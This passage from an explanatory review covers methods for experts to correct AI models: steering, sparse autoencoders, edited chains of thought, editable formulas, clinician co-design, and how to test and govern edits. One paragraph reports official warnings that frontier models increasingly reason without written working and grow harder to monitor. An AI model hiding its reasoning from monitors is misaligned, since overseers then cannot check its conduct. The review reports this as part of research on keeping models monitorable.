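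The "best" concept setting is also odd, because it switched the hazard concepts off. The result looks more like chance than a correction. With random concepts switched off, the model flagged 31% of the hazards it had missed before and 38% of those it had caught, so its first answer was a poor predictor of its second. The baseline answers were randomly sampled, so rerunning the unchanged model might have reversed a similar number of them, but the study doesn't include that control.

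The autoencoder result is just as hard to interpret. Basu and colleagues trained the autoencoder on 62,662 tokens, all from these 400 cases, or fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features. It was barely sparse, with about 1,455 features active on each token, compared with around 10 in the autoencoders that Jørgensen and Hansen used. It had 3,695 features associated with hazards, but many of those may have tracked who wrote the case. Clamping changed no outcomes, even at double strength. The changes may have been too small to matter, or the code may have failed to apply them. A simple way to check the code would have been to raise a feature until the text became garbled.

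Steering at strength 10 had an effect, and this is the most encouraging result in the study. The choice of direction mattered, since at strength 5 a random direction corrected 3 misses but caused 9 new ones, while the computed direction corrected 10 more misses than it caused. But the researchers tested the direction on the same hazards they had used to compute it, and they don't report its effect on the 256 benign cases. Those cases matter because steering pushes every case the same way, which in a simple weighted-sum model would be equivalent to lowering the threshold for an alarm. A model that raised the alarm for everyone would correct all 79 misses and cause no new ones, but it would be useless for triage.

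Physicians wrote and judged the cases, but statistical procedures selected every concept, feature and direction. No physician examined a feature and decided whether it mattered too much or too little. The study therefore tested automatic steering and offers little evidence about what an expert could do with the same controls. Basu and colleagues recommend that regulators require evidence that an interpretability tool corrects errors, which is good advice regardless of any flaws in their experiment.

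### Fifty-five features that had nothing to do with the job

People did choose the features in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), and the results were much better. The team trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by recognising gender.

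Using autoencoders for every layer of the model, the researchers estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's performance, and selected the 67 features with the largest effects. They inspected each one by hand, looking at the texts that activated it most and the words that became more or less likely when they removed it. They judged 55 features to be irrelevant to a person's profession, such as one that promoted words associated with women, and set all 55 to zero. As an optional last step, they trained the classifier further on the same biased data with those features still removed.

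The test used equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table's gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column shows the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
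| Features removed, then trained further | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After further training, the classifier did about as well as one trained on data without the bias, although nobody had supplied any biographies of male nurses. Removing a feature before retraining can lead a model to rely on correlated features instead, as Caruana and colleagues warned about the asthma column. Here, further training slightly weakened the link with gender, perhaps because the team had removed so many of the features that contributed to it.

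The method depended on the autoencoder. The researchers tried to judge the model's individual neurons in the same way but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced data to pick the 55 most harmful neurons, removing them raised accuracy only to 75.5%.

This task was easier than triage in several ways. The classifier chose between two answers and wrote no text. There were only 67 features, few enough to review in an afternoon. The team was removing a signal, whereas Basu and colleagues were mostly trying to strengthen one. It takes no special training to see that a feature for women's names is irrelevant to whether someone is a nurse. The researchers also judged the features themselves, having built the bias into the data and knowing what to expect.

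A clinical version would be a better test of expertise. A physician could review the features behind a hazard probe like the one Basu and colleagues trained. If some features responded to the tidy phrasing of invented cases, she might notice this and remove those features.

### Steering against a written instruction

People can also change a language model's behavior simply by asking, or prompting, it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting for 500 concepts, on versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each method had to make the model work a given concept into its answers to ordinary requests. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the request and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated zero on any one of them scores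 zero overall.

The benchmark also measured how well most methods detect a concept in a text, which turned out to be a different skill.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.615 | not tested |
| Direction trained to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
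| Autoencoder feature, chosen with examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Instructions clearly worked better than adjusting a direction inside the model. Strengthening the direction didn't close the gap, because each increase made the model worse at following the request.

The autoencoders may have done badly partly because of their labels. Wu, Arora and colleagues took these from an automatic labelling system, which they say tends to describe single words and miss broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore used labels from people. They took posts from online forums on subjects such as biology, chemistry and law, where users tag their own questions, and matched each feature to the tag it predicted best. Steering with these features worked about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, but instructions still worked better. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering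 as "controlled damage" to a model, more useful for research than for products.

*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) describes another method, which does beat instructions on this benchmark, by copying their effects. It found that an instruction changes activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering applies the same push at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte trained a small add-on to reproduce the instruction's pattern of changes at every layer. It scored 1.120 on the larger Gemma model, compared with 1.075 for instructions, and 0.871 compared with 0.731 on the smaller one, where answers also became noticeably less relevant to the request. In a separate test of formatting rules, instructions were still well ahead on the larger model (85.7% against 71.9%), and using both together often did best. Training the add-on requires instructions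 that work, and a physician who could write those would already have most of what she wanted.

Results also depend on what the steering is for. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that removes irrelevant variation from a steering direction. With Gemma 2, it scored 0.84 on the AxBench concepts, while a short instruction scored 1.03. But on a test that rewards answers that are both truthful and informative, steering raised the score from 79.5 to 92.2, while the instruction lowered it to 71.9. That test comes closest of all these to correcting mistakes, and the result suggests that steering can improve what a model says as well as its choice of subject.

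A hospital couldn't use any of these benchmarks to determine whether a steered model is safe. A model could express the concept "renal impairment" fluently in every answer and still get the dose wrong. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out that AxBench tests for side effects only by measuring fluency and how well the model follows the request, although other studies have found that steering can reduce a model's abilities or work on some inputs and not others. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) adds that the AxBench concepts are often very narrow and aren't organised by domain.

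### The same information by several routes

Changing one curve in a generalized additive model changes only one term in its sum, but the layers of a large language model build on each other. Each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which all later layers read. If an early layer detects the word "swelling", that information can reach the answer both directly and through any later layer that has used it. For example, if three layers each add 1 to the score for "urgent", setting the feature to zero in one of them leaves a score of 2.

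Later layers can also undo a change. Heyman and Vandeputte compared steered activations with those produced by an instruction. Right after steering at a single layer, the activations were further from the instructed ones than with no steering, but they moved back towards them in later layers. The researchers think the model partly returns to its normal behaviour. Steering at every layer avoids some of this. With the same training objective, it scored 0.871 on the smaller Gemma model, compared with 0.367 for steering at one layer.

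Basu and colleagues give the same explanation for their autoencoder result, but if later layers had only weakened the change, it would probably still have altered a few of the 144 answers. Marks and colleagues could choose features from the whole network, so they could remove gender in many places at once, which may be one reason they succeeded.

Steerling-8B should be less exposed to this problem, since everything passes through its concept layer just before the model chooses a word. But that layer also carries the unnamed concepts and the remainder. In the triage cases, the concepts that Basu and colleagues set averaged 0.053 for detected hazards and 0.051 for missed ones. Those concepts barely distinguished hits from misses, so a physician who adjusts them may have little effect on the model's answers.

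### Directions that carry more than one meaning

A steering direction captures every difference between the two groups of texts used to compute it. If a hospital's examples of allergic emergencies are mostly about children, the direction will partly represent "child", and steering with it may make the model flag any message about a child as an emergency.

Xenos and colleagues measured this effect by drawing about 90% of the examples for ten AxBench concepts from a single group of topics and computing directions from them. A direction built by simple averaging pointed mostly towards the topic, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the topic's own direction (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). Its steering score was 46% lower than with balanced examples. The score for their own method, which favours directions along which the target concept varies more than other concepts do, fell by only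 12%. This method needs examples of many other concepts for comparison, which a clinic with a few dozen messages about one problem may not have.

Autoencoders were meant to separate such mixtures, and their features are easier to interpret than neurons. But in Pythia-70M, the autoencoders failed to reproduce 1% to 15% of the variation in activations, and nobody can label or inspect the missing part.

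Subtracting a direction can have unexpected effects even when the direction has one clear meaning. When Guide Labs subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, words such as "Publisher" became less likely, as intended, but "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely because their vectors happened to point the opposite way. The company now subtracts the concept only from words that the concept would have made more likely.

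### When a label describes the wrong end of a feature

A feature's label usually describes the texts that activate it, but an expert who adjusts the feature needs to know how it affects the answer. A feature might respond reliably to descriptions of allergic reactions, yet adjusting it might barely change the answer because the rest of the network makes little use of it.

In AxBench, the linear probe was among the best methods at detecting a concept but among the worst at steering. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detected a concept in examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. Similarly, the probe in the triage study establishes that hazards and benign cases produce different activations, but not that Qwen uses the difference when it writes an answer.

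Jørgensen and Hansen's results are more hopeful. They expected to need a separate measure of each feature's influence on the output, but leaving it out made only a modest difference. Most features that matched a forum tag well also made the model write about that subject. Better labels may therefore solve part of the problem, at least for subjects that people discuss often. The method worked best with tags that appeared on at least 50 posts, and a rare drug reaction might never get its own feature.

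Marks and colleagues looked at what activated each feature and at what changed when they removed it. A physician could do the same before adjusting an allergy feature in actual use, by turning it up and down on a few hundred old messages, including many harmless ones, and reading what the model recommends.

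## Can experts correct a large model in plain language?

Few physicians have time to test an allergy feature on several hundred old messages. Most would rather tell the model in a sentence what it got wrong. On AxBench, written instructions worked better than most kinds of steering, but a model may follow an instruction only partly, and the expert can't tell from the instruction how fully the model will follow it. Researchers have looked for ways to make the effect of an expert's words more predictable. The simplest is to let her edit what the model has written.

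### Correcting the written findings

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model that reads images can list its findings about a mole before naming a diagnosis. A dermatologist who sees a wrong finding could correct it and have the model answer again, much as they could with a concept bottleneck model.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *NeRD* with an 8-billion-parameter model that separates melanomas from other skin lesions. To create training texts, their software first learned rules from labelled images. Each rule links a pattern, such as "feature A is present and feature B is absent", to a diagnosis. For each training image, the software kept the rules that fitted both the image and its true diagnosis, removed repetition, and wrote the remaining findings as a short text ending in the diagnosis. The trained model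 mentions about 6 findings per image, while a concept bottleneck model for the same images scores all 28.

The team then selected the test images where the model got the diagnosis and at least one finding wrong. A program replaced the wrong findings with the recorded true ones, and the model made a new diagnosis with the corrected text in its prompt. The last row of the table follows from the size of the test set, 395 images.

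| | NeRD | Concept bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases corrected | 73 | 82 |
| Corrections per case | 2.26 | 6.56 |
| Accuracy before | 80.76% | 78.99% |
| Accuracy after | 85.82% | 83.04% |
| Diagnoses that became right | 20 | 16 |

NeRD needed about 8 corrected findings for each corrected diagnosis, and the concept bottleneck model needed about 34. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers counted. Many of the 28 values are alternatives, such as a typical or an atypical pigment network, so one misjudged feature can count as two errors in the bottleneck model.

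No clinician made any of these corrections, although the paper calls the experiment an expert-in-the-loop study. The team also used the correct diagnoses, which a clinic wouldn't have, to select only cases the model had got wrong. Because there were only two possible diagnoses, any answer that changed became right. The test left out the 319 images that the model had diagnosed correctly. If correcting the findings made 20 of those diagnoses (6%) wrong, the whole gain would disappear.

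### When the answer does not depend on the text

When a language model answers again after an expert corrects its text, it still has the photograph and may base the diagnosis directly on that, in which case the correction doesn't help. The last step of a basic concept bottleneck model receives only the concepts, so it can't take the diagnosis from the photograph.

NeRD's results suggest that the influence is limited. The model kept its wrong diagnosis in 53 of the 73 cases, even with every wrong finding in its text corrected. This doesn't prove that it ignored the text, because the concept bottleneck model also kept its wrong diagnosis in 66 of 82 cases, so the true findings may often have supported the wrong diagnosis. But the model's correct diagnoses also came with many wrong findings. About 23% of all the findings it wrote were wrong, or more than one for each correctly diagnosed image.

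The training texts may have contributed to this. The software selected which findings to mention based on the true diagnosis, so the model could learn to pick a diagnosis first and then list findings that suit it. The selection of findings would then reveal the diagnosis regardless of their values, much like leakage in a concept bottleneck model. A dermatologist who corrected the values would not change which findings were listed.

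Language models also give correct answers with faulty reasoning in tasks without images. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that, in school mathematics, correct answers often come with invalid written steps, and more often on harder problems. An expert who repaired such a step would be fixing something the answer hadn't depended on.

The most capable models can now do a lot of work without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests such models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor them are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, gives figures for one of these properties. Without any written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier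 models was about 6 minutes. The problems were mathematical, not diagnostic, but a model that can do this much work without writing it down has little need of six written findings to classify a mole.

Models seem likely to get better at reasoning without written steps. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models that predict text better after their initial training are also better at this. But training can also make the written reasoning matter more. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for putting as much information as possible about its output into its reasoning, and reports that more of the written reasoning then affected the output. A hospital could test its own model by changing a correct finding to a false one in the written reasoning for a few hundred old cases.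 If the diagnosis hardly ever changes, doctors would be wasting their time correcting the reasoning.

### A small model of the large model's opinions

An expert has firmer control if the final decision takes place outside the language model. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, use a language model's judgements to build a small formula that people can read and edit. For a yes-or-no decision such as approving a loan, the formula is

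P(approve) = σ(α + Σ βⱼfⱼ + Σ γᵢⱼfᵢfⱼ)

Each f is a factor, such as stable employment, equal to 1 if favourable and 0 if not. Each β is the weight of one factor, each γ adjusts for a pair of factors, α is the intercept, and σ converts log-odds into a probability. The formula is close to a generalized additive model with two-feature terms, but IDEA learns its weights from a language model's assessments of hypothetical applicants rather than from real applicants' outcomes.

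The language model first proposes the factors, then rates up to 256 combinations of them on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Nobody knows what probability each label stands for, so the software estimates these probabilities together with the formula's weights. For example, if the formula currently gives a combination 60% and "likely" stands for 80%, the software sets a target of about 70%. It then refits the weights, updates the probability for "likely", and repeats these steps until the numbers settle.

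For a new applicant, the language model reads the application and marks each factor as favourable, unfavourable or unclear. It then fills in the unclear ones 50 times with plausible values, and IDEA averages the 50 results. With a 32-billion-parameter model, this editable method gave the right answer in 78.6% of cases on average across five sets of decisions, compared with 73.2% when the same model estimated the probability directly.

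### What happens when an expert deletes credit history

In the paper's loan example, an applicant has a 21.6% chance of approval. An expert decides that credit history should not count and sets its weight to zero, and the chance rises to 52.3%. The log-odds rise from −1.29 to +0.09, so credit history had been lowering this applicant's score by about 1.38.

The effect of such an edit depends on how the formula codes the factor. Another table in the paper lists a weight of +1.43 for "positive credit history", which is coded 1 for a good history and 0 for a bad one. The table below applies that weight to two applicants who differ only in credit history, and leaves out the terms for pairs of factors.

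| | Bad history | Good history |
|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 21.6% | 53.5% |
| Weight set to zero | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| Weight set to zero and 0.715 added to α | 36.0% | 36.0% |

With this coding, deleting the weight doesn't change the prediction for the applicant with a bad history, and it treats the other applicant as if she had a bad history too. The last row restores the average log-odds, assuming that half of all applicants have good histories. Generalized additive models avoid this problem by centring their curves on zero, but an IDEA user has to notice the problem and choose a new intercept.

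Even so, editing the formula removes a factor far more reliably than an instruction does. He and colleagues told language models to ignore a factor, then measured how much the answer still changed when only that factor changed. Depending on the model and the style of prompt, the instruction removed between 6% and 43% of the factor's influence. Setting the factor's weight and pair terms to zero removes all of it. An expert can also ask the software to make one factor count twice as much as another on average, and it finds weights that do this while changing the other factors' average effects as little as possible. Language models prompted to follow such ratios missed them by 63% to 95%. The models tested had at most 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may follow instructions better.

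The guarantee covers only the formula. The language model still reads the whole application, including the credit history, when it marks the other factors. If an applicant once missed a payment, the model may be more likely to mark her employment as unstable, and credit history would then lower her score indirectly. The exclusion test couldn't detect this because it held the other factors constant. The edit also leaves the language model unchanged, so a loan officer who asks it directly will get the same judgement as before.

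### Thirty-eight corrected errors

He and colleagues also asked experts to edit the formula. They took 100 cases that IDEA had got wrong, 20 from each set of decisions, and let the experts delete factors they considered irrelevant or add missing ones. The edits corrected 38 of the 100 answers. When a language model that reasons in writing received equivalent feedback in words, it corrected 12.

This supports the idea that experts can express a correction more effectively through weights than through instructions, but it doesn't show that their edits improved the formula. As in the NeRD experiment, the test included only cases the model had got wrong, so it couldn't show whether edits would spoil right answers. IDEA was right about 68.9% of the loan cases. Edits that corrected 38% of its errors there would still lower its accuracy if they also spoiled more than about 17% of its right answers.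 The comparison with written feedback is also weakened because the researchers chose cases that IDEA got wrong, and the prompted model may have been right about some of them from the start.

Experts may contribute more by adding factors than by deleting them. Three credit analysts independently listed nine factors for the loan decisions. The language model had found six of these, but missed the applicant's existing relationship with the bank, the regional economy and the quality of any guarantor. Adding the missing factors raised accuracy by 2.3%. One applicant had been a customer for 15 years, but no factor recorded this, so changing the existing weights could not have taken it into account. IDEA gave him a 67% chance of approval, which was correct but too cautious, as the real lender had approved him.

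### Telling an agent what to look for

Clinicians can also give feedback while a risk model is being built. *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) presents HACHI, which uses an AI agent (a language model that carries out a series of steps by itself). The agent extracts key phrases from clinical notes, finds which ones are associated with the outcome, and proposes yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient lost consciousness. A language model answers each question for every patient, and a regression gives each question a weight. The agent keeps a new question if it improves predictions for a separate group of patients. Clinicians and data scientists then review the questions, the weights and the wrong predictions, and change the agent's instructions, the data or the code for the next round.

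One team used HACHI to predict which children with head injuries had a traumatic brain injury, from the notes of 400 who did and 400 who didn't. The first five-question model reached an AUROC of 0.92, which surprised the team. One of its questions was whether the child had a brain bleed, which doctors usually learn only from a scan. The team found that many of the children had come from other hospitals already diagnosed. Another question was whether the note mentioned a coma score, which depends more on how staff write notes than on the child. The team removed the children who already had scan results and told the agent to ask only about characteristics of the patient.

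In the second model, a normal coma score raised the predicted risk. The data scientists then required the direction of each weight to match the one the language model predicted on medical grounds. This keeps out strange weights, but it could also hide a useful warning like the asthma term. After the third round, the team found an AUROC of 0.93 at one hospital site and 0.71 at the other, which had supplied only a quarter of the patients. Giving the sites equal weight raised the second site's AUROC to 0.80 and left the first at 0.93.

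A second team predicted kidney injury after general surgery, using notes on 1,600 patients. The agent's first instructions mentioned only patient characteristics, and the team pointed out that the type of operation often matters more. In the next round, the team asked for precise definitions, such as an expected blood loss of more than 500 millilitres, so that different clinicians would answer the questions the same way.

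| Model (AUROC) | Brain injury | Kidney injury | Kidney injury, later patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Round 2 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Round 3 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Round 4 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Established clinical score | 0.75 | 0.64–0.66 | 0.67 |
| List of risk factors, written once | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The kidney results are the better evidence that feedback improved predictions. Performance on later patients rose by about 0.15, nearly all of it after the team told the agent to consider the operation. The more precise definitions did not measurably change performance on those patients, though they may make the model easier to use. For brain injury, a team choosing by AUROC alone would have kept the first model, but its score is inflated, and the later scores barely change. Feedback mainly helped there by removing a serious flaw and improving performance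 at the smaller site.

Feng and colleagues didn't run the agent for several rounds without human feedback, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra search. But they found that searching longer within a round brought no significant improvement, which makes that explanation less likely. All the patients came from one academic medical centre, and the team hasn't yet tested the models on new patients during actual care.

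Clinicians could give their feedback in ordinary words because data scientists sat in the same meeting and turned it into prompts or code. A new prompt was enough to make the agent consider surgery, but removing the transferred children required a change to the dataset, and weighting the two sites required a change to the code. Each round took the team one to two hours. The result is a short list of questions with one weight each. A clinician can check the list in a few minutes and answer the questions at the bedside without a language model.

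### From an objection to a permanent edit

Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, proposes letting experts correct large models without data scientists. A doctor, for example, would question a model in her own words and object to its reasoning, and an agent would then find and permanently change the responsible part of the network. The paper is a research agenda and describes no finished system. Its abstract mentions an evaluation on three safety applications, but the text presents these as future directions and reports no results for them.

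Suppose the model recommends against surgery for a 72-year-old, and the system identifies age as the main reason. The doctor replies that the patient is otherwise strong and that the model gives age too much weight. The agent first turns her objection into hypotheses about the network. Age might directly make the model less likely to recommend surgery, or it might activate a more general representation of risk. To find out, the agent tests the model on young patients with many risk factors and old patients with few. If the agent mistook a risk detector for an age detector and removed it, the model would start to miss real dangers.

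Next, the agent locates the features or weights involved and switches them off to see whether the recommendation changes. It then tries several kinds of edit, such as steering, weight editing and fine-tuning, on separate test cases, and compares how many errors each one corrects and what else it alters. The doctor sees the predicted effects and approves an edit, which the agent applies. Finally, the agent tests whether the error is gone, whether the model's other abilities have suffered, and whether the old behaviour has returned in another form, for example through the patient's date of birth.

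The explanations given to the doctor would come from a second language model, the investigator, which reads the first model's activations and answers questions about them. To train it, researchers give the first model prompts with known properties, such as an instruction to answer as Harry Potter, and record the activations. The investigator learns to answer questions such as which persona the model has adopted. Barez argues that people can trust its answers about a property to the extent that its training covered that property. It is still unclear whether training on personas and similar properties prepares it to recognise when the first model has misjudged a symptom.

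The investigator would also help make the edit. If a doctor says hair colour should not affect decisions about surgery, the agent writes down a question, "Is hair color influencing this decision?", and the desired answer, "No". Training then changes the first model's weights until the investigator gives that answer. But in this example the agent also verifies the edit by asking the investigator the same question. The weights may have changed so that the investigator no longer detects hair colour even though it still affects the decision. A better check would be to change the hair colour in several hundred cases and count how many recommendations change, in line with the behavioural tests Barez also proposes.

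Barez would judge an explanation by how many planted errors experts find with its help, how quickly they find them, and how often they wrongly reject a correct answer. An edit would be judged by the share of new cases it corrects, its effect on related cases, the size of any side effects, and whether it survives further use and attempts to undo it. The comparisons would include experts who see only the model's output, and ROME and MEMIT without the rest of the system. Most studies of weight editing and steering have tested only a few of these measures. The plan also depends on those methods, which often failed to correct errors or damaged other knowledge, and an agent that chooses among them can do no better than the best one available. Barez acknowledges that a network may produce the same behaviour by several routes, and that corrections may interact as they accumulate.

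The record of each correction would be useful even if the edit failed, because it pairs a question with the answer an expert wanted. Barez suggests pooling these records from many experts to train later models. A hospital could also use them to test any new model before doctors rely on it.

### One patient's iron deficiency

In the agenda's main example, the system explains to a doctor that the model linked a patient's fatigue to iron deficiency, which is common at the patient's age. The doctor replies that this patient belongs to a small group in which iron deficiency looks different, and has a specific characteristic that changes the assessment. The agent then edits the model, and Barez says the doctor has improved it "for all future patients from that sub-demographic".

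The doctor's objection contains two claims, one about the patient and one about the group, and she may have good evidence only for the first. In an invented example, 1,000 tired patients from this group consult the model, and it suggests iron deficiency to 400, correctly in 300 cases. The doctor has met one of the other 100. An edit that stops the suggestion for the whole group would remove 100 wrong suggestions and 300 correct ones. An edit limited to patients with the characteristic she noticed might remove 40 wrong suggestions and 5 correct ones. Her sentence fits both edits, so the agent would have to ask which one she meant. Barez wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, and warns that the model should not permanently rule out iron deficiency.

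The agent needs patients from this group with confirmed diagnoses to choose between the two edits, but the doctor's objection supplies only one. Small groups also have the fewest records. If the hospital has ten suitable cases that the model got right, an edit that makes one in ten of the model's correct answers wrong would still pass a test on all ten about 35% of the time.

A second example in the agenda shows how a reasonable-sounding correction could do harm. A patient has a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. The system finds that the model gave little weight to the flight. Barez treats jet lag as the more probable explanation, and steering could direct the model towards it in similar cases. But jet lag doesn't make people short of breath, and breathlessness after a long flight can be a sign of a blood clot in the lung. The model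 should have given the flight more weight, but a permanent edit towards jet lag could lead it to reassure a later patient who has a clot.

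## Who may change a model that others rely on, and how is the change checked?

An edit that permanently makes the model favour jet lag as a diagnosis would also affect the patients of colleagues who would have suspected a clot. Those colleagues may not know that anyone changed the model, and so may get no chance to object.

### When specialists disagree

Colleagues would probably object often to each other's changes. In the ear study by Yi et al., otology professors working alone got 78.7% of the images right. If two doctors with that accuracy made unrelated mistakes, exactly one of them would be right on about a third of these fairly clear-cut images (2 × 0.787 × 0.213 = 33.5%). The true figure may be lower, because doctors tend to make mistakes on the same hard images. Specialists also disagree about the parts of a case. For example, their agreement on some features of pigmented skin lesions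 was low.

There is less evidence about rules, which persistent edits change. The data scientists who tried GAM Changer disagreed about whether to give lower scores to loan applicants with almost no debt. More data could show whether such applicants repay less often, but not whether a lender should hold their low debt against them.

A hospital can let one person, the model's owner, decide what to change. The owner can act the same day, and everyone knows whom to ask when the model goes wrong, but nobody catches the owner's mistakes. A panel can catch more of them but takes longer. In Münster, a panel of three needed four hours for 85 curves.

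A vote is an easier way to filter out bad proposals. In the ear study, clinicians rejected at least 33 of the model's 65 wrong suggestions (51%) and at most 71 of its 1,235 right ones (5.7%). The table shows the results these rates would give for 100 images, 5 of which the model misreads, if the doctors' mistakes were independent.

| | One doctor rejects | Two of three reject | All three reject |
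|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught (of 5) | 2.5 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Right answers rejected (of 95) | 5.5 | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| Share of rejections that are justified | 32% | 74% | 97% |

Requiring two of three doctors to agree catches as many of the model's errors as relying on one doctor, with a sixth of the false alarms. Requiring all three to agree misses most of the errors. A real vote would be less accurate, because doctors with the same training make some of the same mistakes.

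Hospitals can also keep separate local versions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, asks manufacturers who plan such versions to describe the local conditions that justify them (*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2024). A change in how one hospital measures blood clotting is a good reason, and a better one than a difference of opinion, which would make a patient's risk score depend on which hospital she went to. Each version also needs its own tests, and a small hospital may have too few cases to run them.

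Outcome data, where they exist, should settle disputes about facts. Other disputes are about values, such as how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed emergency. For these, it seems most workable for a named owner to hear from a panel and then decide, because someone has to answer for the result.

### Writing the tests before the edit

Suppose a physician wants the clinic's message-sorting model to stop recommending routine appointments for children whose lips swell after a new medicine. She first writes down that messages about swelling of the face or throat after a new medicine should get an emergency recommendation, and that all other recommendations should stay the same. She also writes down what would make her drop the edit, such as evidence that it could make more than 1% of the currently correct answers wrong.

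Next she collects test messages, before anyone edits the model. If she waited, she might choose messages that the edit happens to handle well. The FDA also recommends that manufacturers set acceptance criteria in advance and keep test data away from the people developing the model.

She needs several kinds of message:

- **Target cases.** These are missed allergic emergencies that nobody used to make the edit.
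- **Rephrasings.** A parent may write that a boy's mouth "has gone puffy since the tablets", misspell the drug or write in Spanish.
- **Unrelated cases.** These include requests for repeat prescriptions, but also near misses such as a lip swollen by a football, where an overly broad edit would do the most damage.
- **Subgroups.** She counts the results separately for infants, for each language and for each clinic, because a good total can hide a bad result in a small group.

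Ordinary rephrasings may not be enough to check an edit to a language model. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) presents MEMENTO, an auditing method that searches for prompts which bring back a model's old answers. It recovered some of those answers after edits that had passed the usual tests.

She then compares the edit with a random change of the same size in the same part of the model, and runs the unchanged model a second time. If the random change corrects as many missed emergencies, she has no evidence that her edit has anything to do with allergies. In the triage study by Basu and colleagues, changing the hazard concepts did no better than changing random ones.

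### How many clean cases rule out harm?

Suppose she tests the edit on n messages that the old model answered correctly, and the new model gets all of them right. If the edit really spoils a share p of such answers, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. The last column applies the bound to a year in which the old model would have answered 50,000 messages correctly.

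| Clean test cases | Highest failure rate still plausible | Spoiled answers a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 4,750 |
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |

So 300 clean cases are barely enough for her limit of 1%. A single failure among them raises the bound to about 1.6%, and she would then need about 475 cases in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%. The bound is looser for subgroups. If one message in ten is about an infant, 300 clean cases include only about 30 about infants, and the edit could still be spoiling 9.5% of those answers.

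Reusing a test set weakens the guarantee further. Suppose software tries 20 edits on the same 300 messages, and each edit spoils 1% of answers overall. Each edit has a 4.9% chance of passing with no failures. If the edits' failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this kind of problem when they use test data more than once. The simplest way is to test the chosen edit on a final set of messages that played no part in choosing it.

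The formula also assumes that the test messages resemble the ones the clinic will receive. The physician would learn very little from three hundred tidy textbook cases about how the model handles hurried messages from parents.

The clinic can do much of the checking without knowing the correct answers. It can run last year's messages through both versions of the model and list every recommendation that differs. If 240 of 40,000 differ, the edit can't have made more than 0.6% of the recommendations worse, and a physician can read all 240. This works only if each version always gives the same answer to the same message, so the clinic has to switch off any random sampling first.

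### A second reviewer, a slow release and a way back

A clinician who didn't propose the edit should review the answers that changed, ideally without knowing which version of the model produced each one. When clinicians' judgements define the right answer, the FDA asks how many clinicians took part, what their qualifications were, what information they had and how the manufacturer combined their judgements. A hospital could record the same details in a few lines.

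The clinic can then run the new version alongside the old one for a few weeks, showing staff only the old recommendations while the reviewer compares the two. After that, one clinic can start using the new version, followed later by the others. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will track harmful events for each update, whether users can decline an update, and what would trigger a return to the previous version.

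To return to the old model, the clinic needs a complete copy of it. GAM Changer's edit history serves the same purpose for curves. Edits to a neural network can interact, so if the third of ten edits proves harmful, it is safest to go back to the original, reapply the other nine and test the result again. The clinic also needs a list of the patients whose messages the edited version handled, so that staff can review their cases, as general practitioners had to after the QRISK2 error.

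### What American change plans allow

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs new FDA authorization for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 created an exception, which the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* summarizes. A manufacturer may submit a predetermined change control plan with the device and, once the FDA has authorized the plan, make the changes described in it without applying again.

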